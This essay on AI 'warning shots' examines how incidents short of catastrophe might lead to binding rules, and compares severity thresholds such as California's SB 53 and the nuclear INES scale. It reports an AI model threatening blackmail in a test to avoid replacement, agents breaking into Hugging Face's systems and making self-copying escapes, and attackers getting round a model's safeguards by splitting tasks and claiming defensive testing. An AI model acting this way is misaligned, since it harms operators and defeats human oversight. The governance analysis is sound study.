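# Warning shots in AI governance: how incidents short of catastrophe are supposed to become binding rules

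## The idea and the terms it rests on

In AI governance, the field that deals with rules for building and using artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives decision-makers evidence of a larger danger of the same kind. For example, an AI system could escape a test environment and engineers could shut it down the same afternoon. Many people who work on AI risk expect such an event to lead to laws that papers and open letters have so far failed to produce.

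People expect warning shots to prompt binding rules because the existing evidence of catastrophic risk is easy to dispute. The worst things people fear from AI, such as a system that nobody can switch off or an epidemic engineered with a model's help, have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. The evidence consists largely of arguments, laboratory tests and expert guesses, and the guesses vary widely. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test set for automated policy analysis, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 published AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, while the mean was 16 per cent. A legislator who prefers not to act can therefore easily find a qualified person who agrees.

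Legislators also tend to act on things that have already happened. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* describes governments as often reactive by design, and argues that an incident is politically valuable because it lets advocates ask for a response to a failure everyone has seen instead of a scenario. A limited disaster may therefore lead to binding rules when forecasts cannot. This process can fail at any step. The event may come too late, for example, or the public may blame it on one careless company.

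### Who can make rules, and which rules bind

The rules concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, so no existing regulator (for medicines, say, or aircraft) is clearly responsible for it. A few companies build these models and hold most of the information about what the models can do and how they fail.

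Companies can make rules for themselves, and several have published policies on when they would hold a model back, but a company can drop such a policy whenever it wants. A regulator, a public agency with a defined job, can give companies orders, but only within the powers a legislature has granted it. Legislatures pass statutes, which apply to companies that operate or sell in their territory. Treaty bodies, such as the United Nations and its agencies, give governments a place to negotiate treaties. A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states then have to impose its duties on their own companies.

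A binding rule creates a legal duty. For example, a single paragraph in an aviation regulation can ground a fleet. Advice, declarations and pledges are non-binding, so a company can ignore them without penalty. Wording is a poor guide to whether a text is binding, since thirty governments can sign a declaration full of the word "must" without creating a legal duty for any company.

Lawyers call non-binding rules soft law, and AI has plenty of it. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* lists UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union among the bodies that have endorsed principles, standards or recommendations, and argues that soft law is useful where hard law and enforcement are missing. Some soft law may also advance towards binding rules, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind "iterative". He worries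 about the excess of principles and declarations that keep sounding urgent but have no enforcement behind them, because they gradually lose credibility, like the boy who cried wolf. If he is right, officials who have already heard many urgent declarations may be less alarmed by a warning shot.

Even binding rules can leave alarming AI incidents unreported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveyed the rules in countries that have AI ambitions but are not in the class of the United States or China. Where a country has no general AI statute, the only duty to report an AI incident may come from a law about something else, such as data protection or banking, and apply only to the events that law was written to cover. If an AI system does something alarming but leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and makes no suspicious transaction,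 there may be no duty to report it. The survey found no binding duty in any of the jurisdictions to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. Authorities could learn from near misses before serious harm occurs, but in these countries they hear about them only if someone volunteers the information. India deliberately leaves out the penalty. Its guidelines for a national AI incident database promise that a report will carry no threat of punishment, which may well be the better way to get people to report.

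*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, attributes the shortage of binding international rules for frontier AI companies to incentives rather than a lack of foresight. In its account, as of March 2026, the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no reason to bind them by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Middle powers fear losing access to the technology, and most international institutions have no means of enforcement. The paper argues that better summits will not fix these problems but that a crisis might, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens the players who would otherwise veto them.

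This is the warning-shot expectation stated in terms of institutions, though Wilkinson and colleagues use the word "crisis", and some of their precedents (the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, the financial crash of 2007–08) were so damaging that few people would call them warnings. They argue that past crises often produced governance of some kind, but not reliably good governance, and that its quality depended heavily on what people had prepared beforehand. They therefore advise drafting treaty texts now and giving government AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency.

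### Five stages from an incident to a working rule

An incident leads to a working rule in five stages, which a dangerous street junction can illustrate. Recognition comes when people with influence read an event as evidence of a wider danger. After a car knocks a child off a bicycle, for example, parents start to talk about the junction as well as the driver. Institutional engagement begins when a body with a mandate investigates, holds hearings or drafts proposals, as when the town council sends an engineer to measure speeds. Non-binding recommendations are advice, declarations or pledges that people can ignore without penalty, such as a council sign asking drivers to slow down. A binding mandate creates a legal duty, such as a speed limit backed by a fine. Durable enforcement means that the mandate still has staff, inspections and penalties after public attention has gone, so that ten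 years later the speed camera still works and the council still issues fines.

The stages are an analytic scheme for comparing how far unlike cases got, not a law of politics. A council can skip the advisory sign and start fining drivers the week after the accident. It can also commission a study and leave it unused until the parents have stopped calling. This is a stall, a halt at one stage that lasts long enough for attention to lapse before the next.

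Progress toward binding rules can also be reversed. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the US government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *GPS-Bench* classifies the rescission as an "enforcement gap", its term for cases where people can observe a violation but nobody has the authority to impose consequences, or that authority has been removed. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can rescind it just as quickly.

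The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a separate scale with five severity levels for loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside its authorised limits in ways its operators cannot promptly stop. IST's scale grades the incident, while the five stages above describe what people do about it. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether operators can still reverse the situation. An incident's severity does not determine whether the law changes, since even a harmless incident can frighten a parliament into acting.

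### How the expectation entered AI debates

Early arguments about AI risk, which *Preparing for a warning shot* associates especially with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, held that the situation would go from apparently fine to unrecoverable so quickly that nobody would have a warning to react to. On that view, planning how to respond to an incident is a waste of time.

The phrase "warning shot" came into use with a story about gradual failure. *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), imagines an economy that relies more and more on AI systems, some of which seek influence and behave well only as long as that brings them more of it. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money. People broadly understand what is happening, but they cannot tell how deep the problem goes, and fixing it may be expensive. Society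 may therefore not "muster up a response until we have a clear warning shot". Christiano adds in the same sentence that if people are good at stopping small failures early, medium-sized ones may never happen. In his scenario, society then passes the point at which it could recover from many systems failing together. Handling minor incidents well can thus remove the evidence that would have justified preparing for a major one.

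*What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, credits Christiano's essay with the first use of the term in the AI safety literature. Christiano did not define it, which suggests he expected readers to understand it already, and people have since used it in broader and narrower senses.

The expectation has a technical basis as well as a political one. Weak AI systems are worse than strong ones at judging whether someone will catch them. If AI systems are inclined to grab resources or evade their operators, people should therefore see clumsy attempts before skilful ones. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that present systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its chances and fail in public. The same reasoning implies that clumsy attempts will become rarer as systems improve, whether or not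 anyone has removed the inclination.

Interest in the role of governments grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* is a forum post from the aftermath (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Its author had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, fearing they would respond by investing in it. That position "completely changed" after ChatGPT, and the post calls above all for people who will prepare governments to react fast when a warning comes.

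By 2025 that preparation had become a research programme. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out about 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff think the present course will probably end in catastrophe. Their central proposal is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They want governments to build it before the political will to use it exists. One of their questions is how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency to limit the immediate harm and learn the right lessons from it. Their proposal does not depend on a warning shot, but if one comes, an Off Switch would give frightened governments a ready way to halt development.

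Others who share their fears think it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum analysis from 2026, lists eight conditions an event would have to meet to lead to effective action. For instance, people would have to blame AI for the event and turn against further AI development because of it, but the natural reaction to an AI-assisted cyberattack may be to buy more AI for defence. The analysis finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever draw an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that the signs will be clear enough to read. It compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but have not worked out that mercury is poisoning them.

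Still, some people whose support would matter have made it conditional on such evidence. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The post dates from before July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Related incidents at other organisations came to light around the same time. A reader who found the post afterwards commented that this seemed to be what it had described, and that the AI safety community might have been better placed if more people had read it.

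## What counts as a warning shot

Whether that commenter was right about the Hugging Face break-in depends on what counts as a warning shot. Some people define the term by what the AI system did, others by how much damage it caused, and others by how people reacted. The definition determines whether events could disprove the claim that "warning shots change minds."

### Content, harm and effect

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines warning shots by the kind of behaviour involved. They are early attempts by AI systems to gain resources or influence in ways their designers never intended, made while people can still notice and correct them. A system might lie to its developers, break out of a contained environment or tamper with the signal that rewards it during training. The attempt still counts if researchers provoke it on purpose in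 a setting where they are confident they can control it. Carlsmith does not count ordinary errors, such as false answers from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as warning shots for the dangers that worry him most.

Carlsmith writes that this "tangible evidence" should get people very worried, but he also gives several reasons why they might not do enough about it. His definition therefore allows for a warning shot that everybody sees but that leads to no action. The definition is narrow, though, because it excludes incidents that reveal nothing about a model's own aims. If a criminal used an obedient model to attack a hospital network, the attack would not count, however alarming it was.

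Other definitions depend on how much damage the incident does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build AGI, defines a warning shot as a limited disaster that does not threaten humanity's existence. The *Warning shot* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that happens to lower the risk of extinction by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. Under this definition, an AI system that escaped its test environment but did no harm before engineers shut it down would be at most a "warning sign". The essayist Gwern writes in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, and that if something does, the right word is "disaster". The same term can therefore mean an event with no victims or one with millions. AI Impacts,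 a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people use this term and related ones inconsistently.

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defines a warning shot by its effect. It is an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of "AI research" (presumably research on AI safety). He later added the threshold that more than half of the relevant people who are sceptical or dismissive at the time have to change their minds. His example is an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician, which tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. He thought this unlikely, because a system weak enough to fail would probably realise it and wait.

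One commenter replied that this was a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably not clear as a warning about extinction-level pandemics, and that under such a definition there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The commenter expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting, and thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem. A looser definition, which also depends on people's reactions, counts any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public. It includes accidents, the discovery of the ozone hole and perhaps the release of ChatGPT.

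### Why the reaction has to stay out of the definition

If a warning shot is defined as an event that changes minds, then an event that people ignored was not a warning shot. This makes "warning shots change minds" true by definition, so although people usually mean it as a forecast, it gives no reason to expect that the next AI accident will change anything.

Defining warning shots by their effect would also spoil any attempt to learn from history. Suppose ten incidents give equally good evidence of a larger danger and legislators react to two of them. A researcher using this definition would count only those two and conclude that warning shots always work. Under a definition by content, all ten would count, and the success rate would be one in five.

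Gwern objects that the circularity lets sceptics avoid committing to anything. Someone who will take AI deception seriously only after a warning shot has promised only to be convinced by "an event which convinces me of that risk". In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht describes advocates doing something similar. When challenged about proposals that have no political chance, they answer that a wake-up call is coming, meaning an AI-driven event that will create the kind of political attention they favour, though a real event need not do so.

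Kokotajlo's threshold also produces odd results for very large events. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of how sceptics about AI risk would respond to an escalating series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The sceptics would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. That more than doubles the figure, but few people would call it a change of mind, so under Kokotajlo's threshold even events that killed 100,000 people might not count as warning shots. People may well be wrong about how they would react to a disaster, but it would still be strange to have to poll them before deciding whether it was a warning shot.

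Kokotajlo's question is useful because anyone preparing for an incident needs to know which events would persuade sceptics. But it assumes that some warning shots will not persuade them. Oliver Guest notes in a footnote to *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* that people generally make clear whether they mean a warning shot that brings political change or one that does not. They could not make that distinction if political change were part of the term's definition.

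Changed beliefs need not change behaviour either, as the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* illustrates. Each developer in a race compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would hurt leader and follower alike, so its harm, D, lowers both payoffs equally and cancels out at the point where a developer is indifferent between them. An event that convinces everyone that D is larger therefore leaves the pressure to rush much as it was, unless governments respond with something that alters the payoffs, such as liability for the harm. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster is equally harmful whoever wins. A developer who thought that holding back would make the disaster less likely would also have a reason to slow down.

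### A working definition

A definition that people can apply before they know the reaction needs four conditions:

- The event happened, or somebody demonstrated it. A forecast or a novel may frighten more people, but it is not an instance of anything going wrong.
- Its harm was limited, which means it fell short of the catastrophe that people want to prevent.
- It shares a mechanism with that catastrophe. The process behind the event could produce the larger harm if the system were more capable, more widely used or less well guarded.
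- Someone able to act can learn of it. If a company's engineers find an escaped agent and delete the logs, the event may warn the company's managers but it cannot warn a government.

The definition leaves open whether anyone changes a law, or even an opinion.

The mechanism condition matters most, because a warning shot warns of a particular danger. The If Anyone Builds It page gives the example of a terrorist who builds a biological weapon with a model's help. AI companies could reply that the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands. A small attack of this kind would be a warning shot about misuse, but it would provide little evidence about whether people can keep control of a much more capable system.

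A strong reaction does not prove a shared mechanism. According to the same page, the United States responded to the September 11, 2001 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

The cause of an incident can also be very hard to find. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in January 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, so they knew what to change in the next spacecraft. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with AI developers, who cannot trace a misbehaving model's fault in that way and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Carlsmith explains that retraining may not remove the fault. If trainers penalise a model for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies they would detect, so nobody knows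 whether the cause is still there after the visible behaviour stops.

Gwern would say that the mechanism condition brings back the old problem. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact", because what one person takes for a warning another takes for a minor, easily patched bug. He is right that someone has to make a judgement and that others will dispute it. But engineers can make this judgement from the logs before any parliament responds, and later evidence can show that they were mistaken, whereas a definition by effect leaves only opinion polls to investigate.

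### Three kinds

Some warning shots do harm, such as when an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and the company loses data and a week's work. Others are near misses, such as when an engineer happens to notice that the agent has stolen a working password. A third kind is the demonstration without harm, in which a laboratory test or a new release shows what a system can do or is inclined to do without endangering anyone.

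In a demonstration, unlike a near miss, testers rule out the harm before they begin, for example by connecting the system to a fake network. They can wrongly believe they have ruled it out, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The kinds are also easy to dismiss in different ways. After a near miss, people can point out that nothing happened. Gwern compares this to arguments about the Cold War, in which one person lists the times commanders almost launched nuclear weapons and another answers that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War. *If Anyone Builds It* records the usual replies to laboratory results: the model tried to escape in only a small fraction of runs, the scenario was contrived, and perhaps the model was just playing a role.

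Sydney, the persona of the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, got an even milder reception. It threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found it funny, and Gwern describes how they spread memes about it and set its words to music. It still showed publicly that a large company could release a chatbot without knowing how it would behave. That makes it a small warning shot that people mostly enjoyed, which Kokotajlo's definition does not allow for.

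### Focusing events, risk awareness moments and fire alarms

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that is harmful or alarming and draws public and official attention at the same time. A warning shot doesn't have to draw wide attention and can appear only in a technical report that few people read. Unlike a warning shot, a focusing event can be a full catastrophe, such as an earthquake that flattens a city, and it need not point to anything worse.

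Guest, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". This describes a state of opinion, which can develop gradually or through a persuasive book, without any incident. Who has to be concerned depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders, while national regulation needs people in government. In Guest's account, people who fully accept the danger may still fail to act on it. The measures may take too long to set up, or people may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Countries may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

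The idea of a "fire alarm" comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and it is more about the embarrassment of reacting than about evidence of danger. The essay starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Eight groups of three students completed a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 per cent of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone looks calm to everyone else.

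Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. In this analogy a warning shot is smoke, and Yudkowsky expects the smoke from AI to stay arguable, so that no event will ever work as an alarm. Grace (2021), in a reply to him, interprets this as the claim that no AI development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is acceptable rather than embarrassing. Later writers have used "fire alarm" more loosely. The reference page *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* ties it to AI reaching a high level of capability, usually without damage or misbehaviour, and adds that some people now leave out the social psychology.

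### Five hard cases

The four conditions give a clear answer for some events and an argument for others.

| Case | Happened or demonstrated | Limited harm | Shared mechanism | Someone able to act can learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Blackmail test of Claude, 2025 | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, none | Probably, for loss of control | Yes |
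| AI-run espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | Yes, because Anthropic published it |
| Suicide after long use of a chatbot | The death, yes; its cause is often in dispute | Yes, in scale | Partly | Yes |
| Incident staged to persuade | Only if the stagers are open about it | Usually | Depends on what the stagers supplied | Yes |

ChatGPT is the most disputed of these. People who judge by effect can call it a warning shot, because about 100 million people used it within two months and it made AI risk a subject for governments. But nobody caught it doing anything dangerous, and researchers mostly knew already about the abilities it showed the public. Greater ability plays a part in every larger danger, so if that were enough, every strong new model would be a warning shot and the term would be useless. ChatGPT's release in 2022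 should not count, because a release should be called a warning shot only when the ability is itself the dangerous part, as with a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software unaided.

Alarming safety evaluations are better candidates for warning shots. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version it threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, which is a fair reason to doubt the percentage. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the behaviour could occur outside a test, because a model that will act against its operators to avoid replacement could do the same with real emails.

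In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the job into harmless-looking pieces and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical details needed to check it. If the account is right, the incident was a warning shot about misuse, because it did actual harm and a better model in the same hands could do far more. It was not a warning about loss of control, since the model was doing what the attackers wanted.

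The deaths of people who had confided in chatbots are harder to classify. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. A court may take years to decide what caused a death like this. *If Anyone Builds It* treats such cases as a warning about much more capable systems, because chatbots went on feeding users' delusions after their developers had told them not to. In both cases, developers cannot reliably remove a behaviour they never wanted. That is evidence about control, but a chatbot that flatters a desperate person is not trying to gain anything, and most legislators will see a matter of child protection or product safety. The deaths are plainly warning shots for the danger that chatbots will harm vulnerable users in very large numbers, because the mechanism is the same.

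Barnett and Scher ask how people could stage controlled scenarios that are safe and still work as convincing warning shots. They mention "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. A demonstration can count even if it is meant to persuade, just as a crash test is staged but people still learn something true about the car from it.

The value of a staged incident as a warning depends on how much of the behaviour the researchers put in. If an agent copies itself to another server while doing an ordinary office task, the dangerous step came from the agent, but if researchers told it to survive at any cost, they have learned mainly that it follows instructions. Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad trait, fall somewhere between. They cannot show that the trait arises unprompted, but they can show whether ordinary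 safety training removes it. Gwern expects that even real tendencies may take so much prompting to bring out that everyone will say the tester induced them. Researchers can partly answer this objection by publishing their instructions and the number of scenarios they tried before finding the frightening one.

Someone who secretly orders an agent to attack and then presents the attack as the agent's own doing has not produced a warning shot, because the event they describe never happened. If the trick came out, officials would have a good excuse to ignore the next incident, even a genuine one.

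## How a warning shot differs from a catastrophe

A warning shot has to fall short of catastrophe, so anyone who uses the term needs some idea of where catastrophe begins. People draw the line by the size of the harm, by whether anyone can reverse it, or by whether institutions can still respond. The same event often counts as a catastrophe by one of these criteria but not by another.

### Size of harm

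Size is the easiest criterion to write into a law, because it comes with numbers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to assess "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI policy, gives the definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

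- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An incident can pass this threshold without any deaths, since 51 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, so money stolen from bank accounts could count. However, the harm has to come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, no single incident would involve more than 50 deaths, and the chatbot would probably not have done anything on the list.

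The bill's threshold dropped to 50 people during drafting. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis gives it as more than 100, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50. An event that killed 70 people would have met only the later threshold.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set a similar threshold. They expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they call consistent with California's SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief. But they also define catastrophes as events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. If a model helped someone release nerve gas in one office building and sixty people became seriously ill, the attack would meet SB 53's threshold but might not fit that definition.

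The comparison with Chinese disaster tiers is loose, because those tiers serve another purpose. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), China's Emergency Response Law, sets out four tiers based on factors such as social harm and extent. It leaves the exact standards to the State Council, China's cabinet, or departments the cabinet chooses. Local governments use similar levels to decide how much relief to mobilise. Baotou Municipal Government's *自然灾害救助响应启动条件*, a table of conditions for starting disaster relief in a northern Chinese city, sets the top level at 20 deaths, or at 100,000 people who need emergency relocation or aid. CGTN's *Top-level emergency response activated for disaster relief in NW China* (2024) reported that Shaanxi Province went from the lowest level to the highest in July 2024, after rain-triggered disasters killed at least 20 people.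 A disaster that kills 20 people can justify a full relief effort without being the kind of event that frontier AI rules exist to prevent.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the figure in SB 53. A law that makes companies plan for accidents needs a low threshold, while a study of global dangers can set a high one. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but, at most, a warning shot by Chin's definition.

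The nuclear industry grades events on a scale instead of drawing one line. Experts working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) labels levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents", with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is enough for Level 4. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is at Level 5 and Chernobyl at Level 7. On this scale, a Level 4 event is roughly a thousandth as severe as a Level 7 event, so the line between incidents and accidents is far below anything most people would call a catastrophe.

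### Reversibility

The size of a harm does not show whether it can be undone. An AI-run cyberattack might destroy $2 billion of factory equipment, which would pass California's threshold, but insurers could pay and the factories could reopen within a year. A model that copied itself to servers nobody could find might not hurt anyone at first, but its developer would have no way to get it back.

The reversibility criterion makes more sense if it applies to the wider situation rather than to each harm, because nobody can reverse a death and every fatal accident would otherwise be a catastrophe. The test is then whether people can stop whatever is doing the harm and return roughly to where they were. In IST's severity scale for loss of control, a similar test separates level 3 from level 4. The extreme case is existential risk, which Chin defines as a threat to destroy humanity's long-term potential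 and treats as a subset of catastrophic risk.

### Whether institutions can still respond

Whether an incident can lead to rules also depends on whether the institutions that make them still function. An event can kill many people and leave parliaments, courts and regulators working, as most did through COVID-19. An attack that corrupted a country's tax records and disabled its government's communications for months might kill nobody, but the officials responsible for investigating it would be unable to do so. Chin's definition partly covers this case, since severe disruption of the political order counts as catastrophic whatever the death toll.

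There is a good argument for rating an incident's severity without counting the response to it. If the authorities evacuate everyone quickly after a radiation leak, people may receive only small doses. Raters following the IAEA manual judge large accidents by how much radioactive material escaped, so that a competent evacuation does not make a serious leak look minor. They also may not use the size of the emergency response as evidence of severity. If catastrophe is instead defined as institutions no longer being able to respond, the same attack could be a catastrophe in a badly run country and a warning shot in a well run one.

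Using a government's remaining capacity to respond as a criterion makes accidents harder to compare, but it reflects how politics works, because a government that cannot function cannot pass a law. This capacity is best recorded separately from the size of the harm. It is also the hardest of the criteria to measure in advance, and neither SB 53 nor INES has a number for it.

### Disasters that warned of something worse

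Chernobyl is at the top of the nuclear scale. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and moved more than 200,000 others later, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. For the people who lived nearby it was plainly a catastrophe, and one that reactor safety rules should have prevented. People in AI governance often cite it as a warning shot too, because it exposed a danger that remained afterwards, that a government might try to hide the next release. The Soviet government had tried to conceal the accident, workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation two days later, and no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. Governments agreed two treaties within months.

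COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, so it passes even Chin's threshold. It was also a warning shot for a pandemic that spreads as easily and kills a much larger share of the people it infects, and it prompted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. SARS, an earlier coronavirus, had been a warning shot for a pandemic like COVID-19. It spread between countries in 2003 before health authorities contained it in about four months.

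The label "warning shot" therefore depends on a reference danger, the particular larger harm that someone has in mind. The claim "COVID-19 was a warning shot" is incomplete until the speaker says what it warned of. Others can then check whether the two dangers share a mechanism and whether the event fell short of the larger one. Without a reference danger, anyone could call any disaster short of human extinction a mere warning, because people can always imagine a bigger one.

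### A week without power

Suppose an AI system evades its developer and shuts down the power grids of several neighbouring countries for a week before engineers contain it.

This would almost certainly be a catastrophe by California's figures. Some people depend on ventilators, dialysis or electric heating, and the dead and seriously injured across several countries would very likely exceed 50. It is less clear whether the event would meet the financial threshold, because much of the cost would be lost output, and a court might have to decide how much of that is a loss of property. The event would fall well short of Chin's figure of several million deaths, so it would be a catastrophe by Chin's definition only if it seriously disrupted the global order.

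Whether the blackout is reversible depends on whether the AI system has wrecked large transformers, which can take years to replace, or left copies of itself elsewhere. If engineers can restore the power and confirm that no copy survives, life can mostly go back to normal. People may have to act before they know whether the damage is reversible. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" within two days. In this blackout the power comes back on the seventh day, but nobody would know on the second day that it was going to.

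The blackout would probably be a warning shot by the third criterion. Many ministries and hospitals have generators, and parliaments could meet once the grid was running. The answer would change if a government fell during the blackout, or if officials were afraid to use the networks they needed for an investigation.

Most of this disagreement comes down to which danger people have in mind. Those responsible for protecting power grids would call the blackout a catastrophe, because it is the disaster they were supposed to prevent. It would be a warning shot to people worried about an AI system that nobody can ever switch off, since engineers eventually switched off the AI system involved.

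### The severity dilemma

A useful warning shot has to be serious enough to make policymakers act but still leave them able to make rules. A small event may prompt no action, as when people turned the Sydney chatbot's threats into jokes. A large one may kill many people before it persuades anyone, or leave governments too busy with the damage to think about its cause. In a severe AI-assisted pandemic, for example, ministries might spend two years on hospitals and vaccines while AI companies kept training new models.

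There may be no level of severity that is enough to prompt binding rules but still short of catastrophe. Some sceptics barely changed their estimates when a survey asked them to imagine 100,000 deaths, which suggests that some people would need an extremely large event to be persuaded, though real deaths might affect them more. For loss of control, the most convincing incidents may also come when the least time is left, because a system that can black out several countries is presumably closer to being uncontainable than one that can only delete a company's files.

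There is some evidence that people respond to things other than the amount of harm, which would make the dilemma weaker than it looks. The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area, and the US nuclear regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. COVID-19 killed millions, yet countries have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or make indoor air cleaner. These cases show that a deadlier event does not always lead to more prevention, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

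Officials can also decide in advance to take harmless events seriously. INES, the international scale for rating nuclear and radiological events, covers failures of safety measures even when they cause no harm. The highest rating for such an event is Level 3, a "serious incident", and it applies only where a failure of every safety measure could have led to an accident at Level 5 or above. For some facilities, raters combine the worst possible outcome with the number of independent safety layers that still worked. An AI version could give a public rating to an incident in which an agent broke through three barriers before the fourth stopped it. The rating would inform people but could not force anyone to act. The IAEA's summary of the scale, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, describes its use as voluntary and advises against using it to trigger an emergency response.

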